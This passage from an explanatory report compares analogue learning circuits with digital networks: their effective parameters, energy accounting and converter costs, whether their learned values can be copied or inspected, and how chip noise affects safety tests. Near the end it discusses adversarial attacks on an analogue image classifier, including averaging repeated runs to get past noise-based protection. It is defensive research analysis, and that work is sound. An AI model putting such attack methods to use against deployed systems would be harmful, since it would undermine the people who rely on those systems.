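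Neither count reliably predicts performance. *Think Fast* (2026) estimates the length of tasks that models can complete half the time without writing out their reasoning. Gemma 4 31B managed tasks of about one minute, matching models more than 30 times its size. Llama 4 Scout, with 109 billion parameters, managed tasks of about six seconds, no better than models with 1 to 3 billion. The prompts were not tailored to any model, so some scores may be too low. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that its model performs as well as DeepSeek-V4-Pro but activates at most 16 billion parameters, compared with V4-Pro's 49 billion.

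A conductance also differs from a digital weight in that it can't be negative, so a circuit often needs two outputs and takes the difference between them. One of Pandey and colleagues' circuits recognises handwritten digits from 64 input voltages and has a pair of outputs for each of the ten digits. That makes 64 × 20 = 1,280 possible connections, of which the circuit uses 1,247. A digital network would need only 640, because its weights can be negative.

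However, each transistor also supplies some nonlinearity, which a digital network adds as a separate operation. Language models reuse the same weights for every position in a text, while the simulated language circuit has separate elements for each of the seven positions it can read.

### Which digital network behaves most like the circuit

A better way to compare sizes is to look for the digital network that behaves most like the circuit. Dillavou and colleagues did this in their November 2025 experiment on double descent, in which error on new data rises and then falls as the ratio of parameters to training data grows.

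Each input was a point inside a circle, given to the circuit as two voltages, and a straight line divided the circle into two classes. The researchers trained the circuit on between 1 and 64 points, mislabelling 7 per cent of them to imitate noisy data, and tested it on an evenly spaced grid of correctly labelled points. The circuit always had 32 elements, so they varied the ratio of elements to data by changing the number of training points.

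The error measured was hinge error, which is zero when the output is at least 2.3 millivolts on the correct side and otherwise equals the square of the shortfall. If the output should be at least +2.3 millivolts, an output of +1 scores (2.3 − 1)² ≈ 1.7, while an output of −10 scores (2.3 + 10)² ≈ 151. An output far on the wrong side therefore adds much more error than one that narrowly misses the target.

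With many training points, the circuit couldn't fit them all and learned a blurred boundary between the classes. With about five, it could barely fit them, and did so by drawing very sharp boundaries, often in the wrong place. The hinge error on new points peaked there. With one or two, fitting was easy, the boundaries softened and the error fell. Under standard training, without overclamping, the error on new points rose steadily as the training set shrank, with no peak.

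Only the hinge error fell after the peak. The proportion of new points that the circuit misclassified kept rising as the training set shrank. Double descent interests AI developers because it lets them improve a model by making it larger. This experiment removed data instead of adding circuit elements, so it doesn't show that a larger circuit would learn more from the same data.

The researchers then trained small digital networks on data generated in the same way. Each network had a first layer of fixed random weights and a second layer of adjustable ones. Networks with 7 or 8 adjustable weights matched the 32-element circuit best.

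For large networks with many inputs, theory predicts that the peak occurs at two training points per parameter. By that ratio, a peak at five points would mean that the circuit had only two or three parameters, too few to draw the boundaries it drew. Dillavou and colleagues attribute part of the discrepancy to the task, which had only two inputs. Their small digital networks also departed from the theory, peaking at about half a training point per parameter, but matched it when the task had 16 inputs.

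The circuit had more than five elements per training point at its peak. Dillavou and colleagues attribute a factor of two to the lack of negative conductances, which effectively halves the number of elements. They suggest that the limited range of the gate voltages, the highest being only about ten times the lowest, could explain the rest. They did not test this separately, for example by putting the same limits on the weights of a digital network.

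The figure of 7 or 8 is approximate. For each type of digital network, the researchers chose the penalty on large weights to make the height of the peak match the circuit's, so the agreement in height is not independent evidence. The figure also leaves out the fixed weights. A network with 8 adjustable weights and three inputs, one of them constant, has 8 × 3 = 24 fixed weights, making 32 in total. This equals the number of elements in the circuit only by coincidence, but it shows how much the comparison depends on what is counted.

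Dillavou and colleagues propose the position of the peak as a benchmark for how many "effective" parameters an analogue device has. By that measure, their circuit would have about one effective parameter for every four elements. That ratio comes from one circuit and a task with two inputs, so it can't be used to convert 13,664 elements into digital parameters.

### Simulated circuits with up to 13,664 transistors

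Nobody has built the larger circuits. Pandey and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, simulated them on a workstation with a 16-core processor. A standard circuit simulator calculated the voltages from the manufacturer's model of a real transistor, and a Python program calculated each change to the gate voltages. They first reproduced the Pennsylvania circuit's XOR and regression results, then moved to three larger tasks:

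| Task | Transistors | Hidden points | Result on test | Digital baseline | With noise and mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classify radar echoes | 147 | 5 | 97.2% correct | 87.5% (logistic regression) | 95.3% |
| Recognise handwritten digits | 1,247 | None | 98.1% correct | About 96% (linear classifiers) | 96.9% |
| Generate sentences from 122 tokens | 13,664 | None | 100% grammatical at the lower randomness setting | None | 99.8% |

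The hidden points are junctions that are neither inputs nor outputs. In the radar task, the circuit used 34 numbers to judge whether an echo showed structure in the ionosphere, a layer of the upper atmosphere. It got 69 of the 71 test cases right, but with so few cases, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 90 to 99 per cent. The baseline comes from published results, which may have divided the data into training and test sets differently.

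The circuit misclassified 7 of 360 digit images, whereas a linear classifier with 96 per cent accuracy would misclassify about 14. Pandey and colleagues also compared different settings on those 360 images, so the circuit may be slightly less accurate on new ones.

The added flaws were modest. Each voltage reading was typically off by 0.5 per cent of the largest input, and the transistors' thresholds varied by 10 millivolts. When the researchers tested larger flaws on the digits, accuracy stayed near 90 per cent for circuits trained with reading errors of up to about 30 millivolts. A trained circuit tolerated more than ten times the usual mismatch with little loss of accuracy.

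The language circuit reads up to seven tokens and gives a voltage for each of the 122 tokens that could come next. A program converts the voltages into probabilities, picks a token and adds it to the text. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At the temperature used in training, 94.8 per cent of the sentences were grammatical and 72.7 per cent did not appear in the training data. At a lower temperature, all the sentences were grammatical and 57.2 per cent were new.

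This task is much easier than the ones language models perform. The training data was 5,762 sentences about quantum mechanics, written in a controlled vocabulary, and "grammatical" means that a sentence follows the grammar set for that data. The circuit also started with some knowledge of language from a digital model, because each token entered as 16 voltages derived from SciBERT, a language model trained on scientific text. A useful baseline would be a digital network with the same inputs and one weight per connection.

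The wiring makes the largest circuits simpler than their size suggests. The language circuit has 7 × 16 = 112 inputs, and a single transistor connects each input to each of the 122 outputs, for a total of 13,664 transistors. Since the simulator holds the inputs at fixed voltages, each output depends only on the 112 transistors attached to it. The circuit therefore amounts to 122 separate circuits that share inputs, each about three and a half times the size of the Pennsylvania circuit. The digit circuit divides into 20 separate circuits in the same way.

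In these two circuits, every element connects directly to an output, so the correction does not have to pass through other elements to reach it. The hard part of training a deep network is working out how to adjust elements that affect the answer only indirectly. Among the three larger circuits, only the radar one had such elements. Training changed the gate voltages between its inputs and hidden points by an average of 4.7 millivolts, compared with 238 to 867 millivolts for the other groups. In the simulations, the local rule worked with thousands of elements, but this is little evidence that it works in deep circuits.

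The published settings also suggest that a physical language circuit would need roughly 46 seconds of learning time. Training used 12 passes through 52,604 examples, or about 631,000 updates. With the component values of the 32-element circuit, the simulated learning rate corresponds to about 73 microseconds of learning per update. Over 46 seconds, a bias of 2.3 volts per second, like the one in the real circuit, would shift a gate voltage by more than 100 volts if nothing opposed it. The gate's whole allowed range is less than 8 volts. The simulation left out most of this bias, so it can't show whether a physical version would learn the task.

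### Setting up a fair comparison

The digit task could provide a fair test of a physical circuit against a digital network. Researchers would need to take five steps:

1. Give both systems the same training and test images, with the same preparation. The task should also be one that simple methods fail at. *Physical Neural Networks Need Nonlinearity, Amplification, and Suppression for Learning* examines how purely linear circuits can appear to classify iris flowers, so success on an easy benchmark may not need the nonlinearity that distinguishes the newer circuits.
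2. Match the accuracy. If the circuit gets 98 per cent and the digital network 96, the researchers should shrink the circuit or enlarge the network until the scores agree, and only then compare energy and speed. Digital neuromorphic chips make this easier. Nourse and Quinn (2026), in *A Spiking Sequence Generator for Polar Trajectories on Neuromorphic Hardware*, found no discrepancies between the spikes and voltages of neurons simulated in software and those on SpiNNaker2.
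3. Match the precision. An analogue circuit that is accurate to about 6 bits should compete with a 6-bit digital network, since 32-bit arithmetic would waste energy on digits that the task doesn't need.
4. Count all the training time, including switching between examples, measuring the outputs and trying different settings. With the switching included, the 32-element circuit took about ten seconds to learn XOR. A digital network with eight adjustable weights might need 100 operations per training step. A microcontroller that performs 10 million operations per second could then complete 50,000 steps in half a second.
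5. Measure energy over the same parts of both systems, including memory, power supplies, signal conversion and whatever supplies the data.

The last step makes the biggest difference to published claims about analogue hardware.

### What picojoules per transistor leave out

The 10 to 20 picojoules per transistor that Dillavou and colleagues report cover only the current through the trained network. The total changes enormously as more of the equipment is included:

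| What is counted | Energy |
|---|---|
| One transistor, one answer | 10–20 pJ |
| All 32 transistors, one answer | 320–640 pJ |
| The same answer, plus a microcontroller that draws 0.1 watts for 100 microseconds to set the inputs and read the output | About 10 million pJ |
| Learning XOR, with 32 update circuits drawing 0.1 watts each for 5 seconds | 16 J |

The microcontroller's figures are assumptions, but any device that does this job will probably use far more energy than the transistors. Learning XOR would use as much energy as 25 billion answers at 640 picojoules each. At one answer per microsecond, the circuit would take about seven hours of continuous work to produce that many.

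A figure in picojoules for the analogue circuit doesn't show an advantage over the digital network, even within the narrowest boundary. According to *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (2026), a digital multiply-and-add uses 0.1 to 5 picojoules in the logic alone. The digital network with eight adjustable weights needs 32 of these operations for each answer, or 3 to 160 picojoules, plus eight nonlinear functions. The analogue circuit's 32 transistors use more than that. However, the circuit is a laboratory prototype made from separate components, and a single-chip version should use much less.

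Digital energy figures also depend on which parts of the system are counted. The same source puts the energy per operation at 10 to 100 picojoules for a complete graphics processor or similar accelerator, because moving data takes more energy than arithmetic. Cooling, power conversion and idle equipment multiply the total by 1.1 to 1.5. Comparing an analogue array alone with a data centre would therefore exaggerate the analogue advantage.

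The gap is largest for learning. If someone built the language circuit from the 2024 update circuits, its 13,664 elements would draw about 1.4 kilowatts and use some 63,000 joules in 46 seconds. Training a digital network with the same number of weights on the same examples would take about

6 × 13,664 × 631,000 ≈ 5 × 10¹⁰ operations.

At 10 to 100 picojoules each, the total is 0.5 to 5 joules. This calculation favours the digital chip, because it assumes that the chip is fully occupied and because nobody designed the prototype's update circuits to save energy. But it shows that a circuit that answers efficiently doesn't necessarily learn efficiently.

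### The converter bottleneck

Most analogue AI chips sit between digital memory and digital processing. A digital-to-analogue converter (DAC) turns each input number into a voltage, the analogue array produces weighted sums of the inputs as currents or charges, and analogue-to-digital converters (ADCs) turn the sums back into numbers. *Compute SNR-Optimal Analog-to-Digital Converters for Analog In-Memory Computing* (2025) reports that ADCs account for up to 60 per cent of the energy used in advanced chips of this kind. When they use that much, eliminating the array's energy use would cut the chip's total by at most 40 per cent.

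*Memristor Technologies for Dynamic Vision Sensors* (2026) cites an analysis of the ISAAC accelerator design in which converters and other supporting circuits accounted for about half the energy and a third of the area of each section of the chip. When noise limits a converter's precision, each extra bit roughly quadruples the power it uses.

Longer sums lose more precision when they are converted from analogue to digital. If the terms can be positive or negative, the largest possible sum grows with the number of terms, but a typical sum grows only with the square root of that number, because the terms partly cancel. With 1,024 terms, a typical sum fills about 1/32 of the range that the converter has to cover. Since 32 is 2⁵, five of an 8-bit converter's bits go to covering values that rarely occur, leaving about three for typical sums. *IMC-CLINIC* (2026) describes this effect and improves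 precision by choosing limits beyond which the converter clips the signal.

Published comparisons disagree about whether analogue arrays use less energy than digital hardware. *IMC-CLINIC* cites 128 trillion operations per second per watt for an analogue chip and 5 trillion for digital arithmetic, both at 8-bit precision and 0.8 volts. This is about 7.8 femtojoules per operation for analogue and 200 for digital, a difference of about 26 times. *Towards Topology-Aware Very Large-Scale Photonic AI Accelerators* (2026) compares whole systems and finds that the analogue design uses more energy per operation than the digital one because of its converters.

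Array size may explain some of the disagreement. The photonics comparison used only 32-by-32 arrays, so each ADC reading covered only 32 multiplications. An array with 512 rows would spread the energy of one reading over 512 multiplications, although the longer sum would need a more precise ADC. The best size therefore depends on the task, and a comparison that fixes the size in advance can favour either side.

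Neural networks also contain steps that analogue arrays don't perform well. *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (2025) mentions normalisation, which rescales signals between layers, and the softmax function, which turns scores into proportions. If these steps run digitally, each can require another conversion from analogue to digital and back. *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators* (2026) notes that digital operations can become the bottleneck for both energy and chip area.

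Suppose that arithmetic takes 40 per cent of a digital system's energy and everything else takes 60. An analogue array that cuts the arithmetic energy by a factor of 26 reduces the 40 to about 1.5, so the whole system uses 61.5 per cent of the original energy. That is an improvement by a factor of 1.6, before counting any converters. Keeping the weights in the array also reduces the other 60 per cent, so in-memory computing can do better than this, but only if the weights fit on the chip. *SMART-AIMC* (2026) models external memory at 3.97 picojoules per bit. Fetching one 8-bit weight would therefore take about 32 picojoules, enough for about 4,000 operations at the analogue chip's efficiency.

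A self-adjusting circuit could avoid many of these conversions because its signals stay analogue from input to output. The advantage would be greatest when a sensor produces a voltage and a motor can use one. If the data comes from digital memory, the circuit needs converters at its edges like any other analogue chip.

### What benchmarks and measurements can settle

Energy measurements of real neuromorphic hardware often produce large ratios, but their meaning depends on the system used for comparison. *Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi* (2026) compares Intel's Loihi 2 chip with NEURON, a standard simulation program, on a model of a roundworm's nervous system. For the full model, Loihi 2 used less than a two-thousandth of the energy, almost entirely because it ran 1,211 times faster. Its power was only 1.8 times lower. A conventional program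 that ran 100 times faster than NEURON at the same power would reduce the energy advantage to about 22 times. Loihi 2 is digital, so none of the saving came from analogue computation.

*GelNeuro* (2026) reports a 3,800-fold energy reduction for recognising textures by touch. Its neuromorphic board drew 19.6 milliwatts, compared with 74.7 watts for the baseline, a powerful desktop processor. That processor would be an unlikely choice for a robot's fingertip. If a microcontroller could do the job equally fast on 100 milliwatts, the board's advantage over it would be about fivefold.

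The choice of model matters as much as the choice of chip. *SymbolicLight V1* (2026) tested a language model that communicates by spikes, which are supposed to save energy because most neurons stay silent most of the time. On an ordinary graphics processor, it drew less power than a version of GPT-2 of similar size, but it was four times slower and used about three times as much energy per token. The processor still performed most of the computation for the silent neurons. These results are little evidence of how the model would perform on neuromorphic hardware, which the paper does not estimate.

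Researchers also draw the energy boundary in different places:

- *Convolutional Sparse Coding via the Locally Competitive Algorithm on Loihi 2* (2026) subtracts the power that the graphics processor draws when idle. This isolates the energy of the calculation, but a sensor that spends most of its time waiting may use most of its energy while idle.
- *The SpiNNaker2 chip* (2026) measures the chip's power supplies separately and includes input, output and other supporting circuits in its totals. This shows where the energy goes, but it does not include other equipment.
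- *RACE-AIMC* (2026) counts its analogue classifiers, communication, controller and digital backup, and leaves out the digital image processing that all the compared systems share. It describes the result as a modelled estimate, not a measurement of a full platform. Leaving out shared parts doesn't change which system uses least, but it makes the percentage saving look larger.

A standard benchmark could leave researchers less freedom in choosing how to compare systems. *NeuroBench* (Yik, Van den Berghe and colleagues, 2023) proposes a shared framework with separate tracks for algorithms and complete systems. The algorithm track uses measures that don't depend on the hardware, such as accuracy, memory and the number of operations. The system track measures speed and energy on real devices. Keeping the two apart helps show whether an improvement comes from a better algorithm or a better chip.

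A benchmark like this can show which of several systems uses the least energy to do a given task at a given accuracy. It can't guarantee that researchers tuned the conventional baseline as carefully as the new device, and a score for a 32-element circuit doesn't show how a million-element version would perform. Operations are also hard to count in a circuit that computes by physically settling into a state, which is why training-compute thresholds are hard to apply to it too.

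### What a small circuit can establish

One working circuit can disprove a claim that something is impossible. The 32-element circuit shows that a physical network can learn a nonlinear task without a processor calculating its updates, and the double-descent experiment shows that imperfect components can be adjusted precisely enough to fit awkward data. Neither result depends on the size of the circuit. Small circuits are also better for studying mechanisms. In a circuit with only two elements, researchers could plot the whole cycle caused by learning bias on one graph, which nobody could do for a model with a trillion parameters.

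It is much harder to draw conclusions from what a small circuit can't do. If each element stores 8 bits, the 32 elements hold 256 bits, enough for two or three English sentences at about 1 bit per letter, and the 13,664 elements hold about 14 kilobytes. A digital network with the same storage couldn't hold an encyclopaedia's worth of facts either, so the circuit's lack of general knowledge comes from its size and is not evidence against analogue hardware.

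Knowledge is also one of the abilities that depend most clearly on size in digital models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that its larger model did much better than its smaller one on factual questions, and attributes the gap to the number of parameters. The smaller model still did well on code and mathematics. A small circuit can't show whether analogue hardware would acquire such size-dependent abilities as it grew. Minor problems in a small circuit could also become serious in a large one, for example if the correction at the output became too weak to detect in distant elements.

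The existing simulations don't isolate the effect of circuit size, because Pandey and colleagues used a different task for each size. They also point out that their circuits learn from one example at a time. Large digital models average the changes from many examples before updating their weights, and nobody has yet found a way for the elements of a circuit to do this locally.

To find out how analogue learning changes with circuit size, researchers would need to train circuits of perhaps 100, 1,000 and 10,000 elements, with hidden nodes between the inputs and outputs, and digital networks of several sizes on the same task. They could do much of this in simulation. *A Fast Algorithm to Simulate Nonlinear Resistive Networks* (2024) describes a method intended for simulating related circuits at large scale. If the circuits' error fell with size as fast as the digital networks' error, that would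 be a reason to expect larger circuits to keep improving. If the circuits' error levelled off, physical circuits of several sizes could show whether component flaws made it level off sooner.

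## Whether what an analogue system has learned can be copied, inspected and tested

The safety arguments of Hinton and of Rager and Webster both depend on how well people can copy and inspect analogue devices. Nobody has built a large self-adjusting circuit to test this on, but engineers have put small, digitally trained networks onto analogue chips, and researchers have simulated the same procedure for language models with up to 14 billion parameters.

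"Copying" can mean four different operations:

| Operation | What it requires | Usual limit |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the stored values | Access to each component, or enough measurements to work its value out | Expensive in dense arrays, and noise makes it inexact |
| Writing them to another device | A way to set each component | Lossy, because components end up near their targets and then drift |
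| Reproducing the behaviour there | A second device that responds to the values in the same way | Lossy because of mismatch, and blocked if the behaviour depends on an effect nobody has recorded |
| Training a second device to imitate the first | The first device's inputs and outputs | Expensive, and rare behaviour may not carry over |

Writing the learned values correctly to a second circuit doesn't guarantee that it will behave like the first. The same gate voltage can give different conductances in two copies of the Pennsylvania circuit, and Thompson's tone discriminator worked less well on another chip even though its digital settings were copied exactly.

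### How a model gets onto an analogue chip

In-memory arrays mostly run digitally trained models, so a master copy exists before the analogue one. IBM's arrays store weights in phase-change memory, whose conductance depends on how much of its material is crystalline. *Analog Foundation Models* (Büchel, Chalas and colleagues, 2025) describes how the equipment programs a device by sending it a pulse, reading its conductance and repeating until the reading is within tolerance of the target. For a target of 10 microsiemens, the readings might be 7, then 9.2, then 10.3, which is close enough to stop. Engineers call the remaining error programming noise, although it stays fixed until someone programs the device again.

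Because this procedure measures conductance directly, it corrects for most of the mismatch between devices. An engineer could copy a transistor circuit similarly, by adjusting each gate voltage until the conductance matched the original's. The match would be less complete, because a transistor's conductance also depends on the voltages at its two ends.

Drift then changes the stored values. A chip can correct the average decline by multiplying its outputs by a constant, but devices don't all drift equally. If two devices fall from 10 microsiemens to 9 and 8, dividing the outputs by 0.85 gives the equivalent of 10.6 and 9.4, which restores the average but leaves both weights wrong.

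Extra hardware can make analogue computation more accurate. *Achieving high precision in analog in-memory computing systems* (Mannocci, Larelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews methods such as error-correcting codes and bit slicing, which splits each number across several devices. The overheads of these methods reduce the savings that make analogue arrays attractive.

### Training one model to tolerate many chips

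Hardware-aware training changes the model instead of the chip. During training, a program adds random errors to the weights each time it runs the model forward, using

noisy weight = weight + γ × (largest weight in the channel) × (random number),

where a channel is the set of weights that feeds one output, and the random number follows a bell curve with a typical size of 1. Büchel and colleagues found that a γ of 0.02 to 0.03 worked best. If the largest weight is 0.5 and γ is 0.02, each weight typically shifts by 0.01. The errors differ at every step, so the model can't come to depend on the errors of one particular chip.

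The program also clips unusually large weights. If the largest weight in a channel is 1.0, it takes the top of the chip's conductance range, and a weight of 0.05 uses only 5 per cent of that range. Clipping the largest weight to 0.5 doubles the small weight's conductance, which makes it easier to distinguish from the noise. In language models, clipping helped more than adding noise, and the combination worked best.

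Büchel and colleagues tested two small language models, Phi-3-mini and Llama-3.2-1B, with simulated programming noise based on measurements of a 64-core IBM chip. They repeated each test with ten draws of the noise, which is like programming the model onto a chip ten times. The averages cover nine benchmarks, one of which is GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems:

| Test | Original digital model | Original model with chip noise | Hardware-aware model with chip noise |
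|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini, average | 70.0% | 62.0% | 66.2% |
| Phi-3-mini, GSM8K | 79.9% | 58.5% ± 8.1 | 71.4% ± 1.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, average | 45.5% | 35.7% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 45.8% | 22.6% ± 1.7 | 30.8% ± 1.4 |

The hardware-aware models did better even though their tests also included rounding by 8-bit converters, which the original models' tests left out. For copying, the spread of scores matters as much as the average. On GSM8K, the scores of noisy copies of the original Phi-3-mini typically differed from their average by 8.1 points, and those of the hardware-aware copies by only 1.0. Two copies with the same score could still fail on different questions.

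This training took about 230 hours on 96 older graphics processors for Phi-3-mini, but it has to happen only once per model, not once per chip. *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators* describes a method that avoids this training by rewriting the weights in an equivalent form. For example, a rotation can turn weights of 8 and 0 into 5.7 and 5.7, which lowers the largest value the chip has to handle. A digital step then reverses the rotation. In simulations of resistive memory with 6-bit converters, one day after programming, the method raised the average score of the 14-billion-parameter model Phi-4 from 27.0 to 72.2 per cent, compared with 74.4 per cent for the digital original. It worked less well on smaller language models.

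A third approach leaves the main weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra weights, called low-rank adapters, to compensate for the hardware's errors. *Efficient transformer adaptation for analog in-memory computing via low-rank adapters* (2024) reports that this raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on a reasoning task under analogue noise from 37.98 to 70.74 per cent. The gap to the digital model fell from nearly 30 points to about 15.

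Benchmarks with short answers may understate the loss. Most language models write one token at a time and can't go back, so a token changed by noise affects everything after it. *Beyond Autoregression* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) simulated diffusion language models, which revise a whole passage repeatedly. Allowing more revisions narrowed the gap between the noisy and noise-free versions, but took longer.

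Tests on physical chips cover much smaller models. Büchel and colleagues mention successful tests of image and sequence networks with fewer than 50 million parameters. The evidence for larger networks comes from simulation, so it is only as reliable as the simulated noise model.

### What this does to the claim that analogue knowledge cannot be copied

These results refute the broad version of the claim. A company can load one digital file onto thousands of analogue chips and get similar, though not identical, behaviour from each. But these chips are not mortal in Hinton's sense, because the learning took place in software and the file would outlast every chip.

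A self-adjusting circuit has no master file, so someone would have to read its values before copying it. This is feasible for small circuits, where equipment can record every gate voltage. Pandey and colleagues published the trained gate voltages of their simulated circuits, and anyone with the software can load them. Their mismatch test on the trained handwritten-digit circuit amounts to a simulated copy, since the gate voltages still worked well on transistors with different properties, without further training. But that circuit learned on ideal transistors, so the test doesn't address Hinton's concern about circuits that have adapted to the quirks of one device.

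An engineer can estimate the weights in a dense array from the outside. If the array is linear, they can apply 1 volt to a single row, and the current in each column gives the conductance where that row and column meet. In *The Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Analog In-Memory Computing*, Lammie, Büchel and colleagues (2024) use a more general method, applying many input patterns, recording the outputs and calculating the conductances that fit best. A 256-by-256 array has 65,536 weights, and 256 independent patterns would determine them all if there were no noise. Repeating each pattern 100 times, for 25,600 measurements in total, would reduce random reading errors tenfold.

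External measurements reveal less about a self-adjusting circuit. In the earlier two-element example, any two conductances in a ratio of three to one gave the same output. Someone who measured only the output could build a circuit that behaved the same but didn't necessarily have the same internal state, and the two circuits might diverge if they continued learning.

Training a digital student to imitate an analogue teacher doesn't require any measurements inside the teacher, and people could copy the trained student freely. Hardware-aware training already uses a form of imitation. The original model generated 20 billion tokens of text, less than 1 per cent of the amount used to train it, and the new model learned to match its predictions. A student starting from nothing would need more text, because the new model started with the original's weights.

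Copying a finished model is also much easier than merging what many copies learn. Digital hardware's advantage in merging is the one that worries Hinton. In the earlier example, two copies averaged their changes and moved a weight from 0.500 to 0.501. If programming the new value leaves a typical error of 0.02, the error is 20 times the change. *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware* (Li, Wu and Chen, 2026) deals with a related problem by accumulating small updates until they are large enough to program. A company could also keep precise digital weights and send only occasional updates to the chips, but the learning would then no longer depend on the analogue hardware.

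So Hinton's claim is strongest for devices that learn in their own hardware and frequently share what they learn. For a finished model, the claim is that copying is expensive and loses accuracy, but current evidence suggests that the loss of accuracy is often tolerable.

### Reading the values and understanding them

The working values in some analogue machines are easy to read. Ulmann and colleagues explain that the integrators in a programmable analogue computer have a HALT mode, which pauses the calculation so that the user can read their values.

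Simulated circuits allow more detailed inspection. For each pixel in their handwritten-digit circuit, Pandey and colleagues calculated how much a small change in voltage would alter each digit's score, then multiplied this sensitivity by the pixel's voltage. For example, if raising a 0.8-volt pixel by 10 millivolts adds 0.2 millivolts to the score, its sensitivity is 0.02 and its weighted contribution is 0.016 volts. They averaged these contributions over the test images to make a map for each digit. Ink in the top bar and lower-right tail raised the score for a 3, while ink on the left, where an 8 has strokes and a 3 does not, lowered it. They also found from the gate voltages that training had effectively switched off 225 of the 1,247 transistors.

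This is a relatively easy case to interpret, because every transistor connects an input directly to an output. In a network with many layers, a weight's effect depends on the other layers, so a complete list of weights explains little, whether the network is digital or analogue.

Larger analogue systems are also harder to read. Abreu and Pedersen note that people can often read only parts of the state of analogue and mixed-signal hardware, which is especially limiting if the system changes as it runs. Suppose a device holds a trillion values and one converter reads a million per second. Reading them all would take more than 11 days, and the values read first might have drifted by the end. A thousand converters would finish in about 17 minutes but would take up chip area. If the system kept learning during the reading, learning bias could also move the values.

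If a model is trained digitally and then transferred to an analogue chip, an inspector can study the master file of its weights. But the chip runs an altered version of those weights, so any finding would still need checking on the chip.

### What noise does to a safety test

Suppose that a system gives a dangerous response in 1 of every 1,000 trials. The chance that 100 independent trials all miss it is

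0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905,

or about 90 per cent. A tester would need about 3,000 trials for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the failure at least once. With a fully repeatable system, running the same input again adds no information, so the tester has to vary the inputs. With a noisy system, the same harmless-looking input may fail only occasionally, so the tester has to vary the inputs and also repeat them.

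Differences between devices make this harder. Suppose that 1 chip in 100 fails in a tenth of its trials and the other 99 never fail. The overall rate is still 1 in 1,000, but the result depends on how the tester divides 3,000 trials:

| How the tester divides the trials | Chance of seeing at least one failure |
|---|---|
| 3,000 trials on one chip | 1% |
| 30 trials on each of 100 chips | 62% |
| 1 trial on each of 3,000 chips | 95% |

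More trials on a single chip can't solve this problem, because that chip is probably one of the good ones.

Büchel and colleagues tested safety behaviour directly with XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. The original Phi-3-mini refused 82.0 per cent of the harmful requests. With chip noise, the average over ten draws of the noise fell to 73.3 per cent, with a standard deviation of 6.7 points, so one programmed copy might refuse 80 per cent and another 67 per cent.

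This doesn't mean that noise specifically removes caution, because Phi-3-mini also refused fewer harmless requests under noise, down from 18.4 to 11.4 per cent, and the original Llama model became slightly more likely to refuse both kinds. The hardware-aware models were steadier. The Phi-3-mini version refused 80.7 per cent of harmful requests with noise (standard deviation 2.5) and 81.5 per cent without it. A safety test of the digital original would therefore be a poor guide to an analogue copy's behaviour, though a better one if the developers had trained the model to tolerate the hardware.

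Test results can also become outdated as a chip drifts. *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators* reports simulations of image classifiers on phase-change memory. With an older correction method, calibrated one second after programming, one classifier's accuracy was 7.2 per cent after five days. With the paper's own method, the image models lost at most 1.7 percentage points of accuracy over the same period. Safety testers would need to know how long ago a chip was programmed and repeat some tests later.

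### Why digital models also vary

Digital inference is not always repeatable either. Many language models choose each token at random from the likely options. Starting the random-number generator from the same seed can reproduce these choices, but answers can differ even when the model always picks the most likely token.

The cause is rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds the result to 100, and adding the other 0.4 leaves it at 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. Real processors keep more digits, but the order of addition still matters. Graphics processors split long sums into parts, and how they split them can depend on how many requests they are handling together. If two tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks,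 and the rest of the answer may then diverge.

Engineers can prevent a digital processor's results from varying between runs by fixing the software, hardware, random seed and order of operations, usually at some loss of speed. A tester who finds a dangerous response under these conditions can reproduce it exactly and trace the calculation behind it. With an analogue chip, the tester can record what happened but can't recreate the noise. This makes rare failures harder to investigate, although repeated trials can still show how often they occur.

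### Whether noise protects against adversarial inputs

Noise might also improve safety by making it harder to find adversarial inputs, which an attacker has altered, often slightly, to make a model give a wrong answer. Finding one usually requires knowing how the model will respond to small changes, and noise makes those responses harder to predict.

Lammie and colleagues tested three kinds of adversarial attack on an image classifier running on an IBM phase-change chip. One follows the gradient to change many pixels slightly, another tries changes to square patches, and the third changes a single pixel. They measured the success rate only on images that the model had classified correctly before the attack. All three attacks succeeded less often on the chip than on the digital versions, but the chip's ordinary accuracy was about 4 percentage points lower.

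That comparison favoured the chip because attackers designed their inputs for each digital version on that version itself, but used a software model to design those for the chip. Lammie and colleagues therefore ran further tests in which the attacker had full access to the chip, estimated its actual weights and measured its responses. These attacks worked better than those designed on the software model, but still not as well as attacks on the digital system.

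An attacker could go further by averaging repeated runs. If a small change to the input shifts the output by 2 millivolts and the noise is 10 millivolts, the shift is hard to detect in one measurement. Averaging 100 runs reduces the noise to 1 millivolt, which makes the shift visible. The attacker still couldn't predict the noise on the final run, but could look for an input that fools the model on most runs. How much protection would survive such an attack is an open question. Lammie and colleagues point out that adaptive attackers have defeated other defences based on rules of thumb.

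The analysis also casts doubt on the idea that unpredictability explains the protection against attack. In simulations, noise that changed on every run and noise that stayed fixed after programming gave about the same protection when they reduced accuracy equally. If fixed errors work as well as changing ones, an attacker who can measure them may be able to compensate for them. Noise added to an array's outputs protected the model more than noise in its weights.

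Lammie and colleagues argue that attacks tailored to one chip would be of little use against many devices at once. This is plausible for attacks that exploit one chip's errors. However, attacks designed on their software model had some success on the real chip, and hardware-aware training makes different chips respond more alike, which could help an attack designed for one chip work on others. Lammie and colleagues also expect analogue devices' protection against attacks to weaken as engineers make the devices more precise, although designers could add noise deliberately. A digital system could add random noise too, and its developers could turn it off when they needed to reproduce a failure.

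## Whether hardware or function decides claims about machine minds

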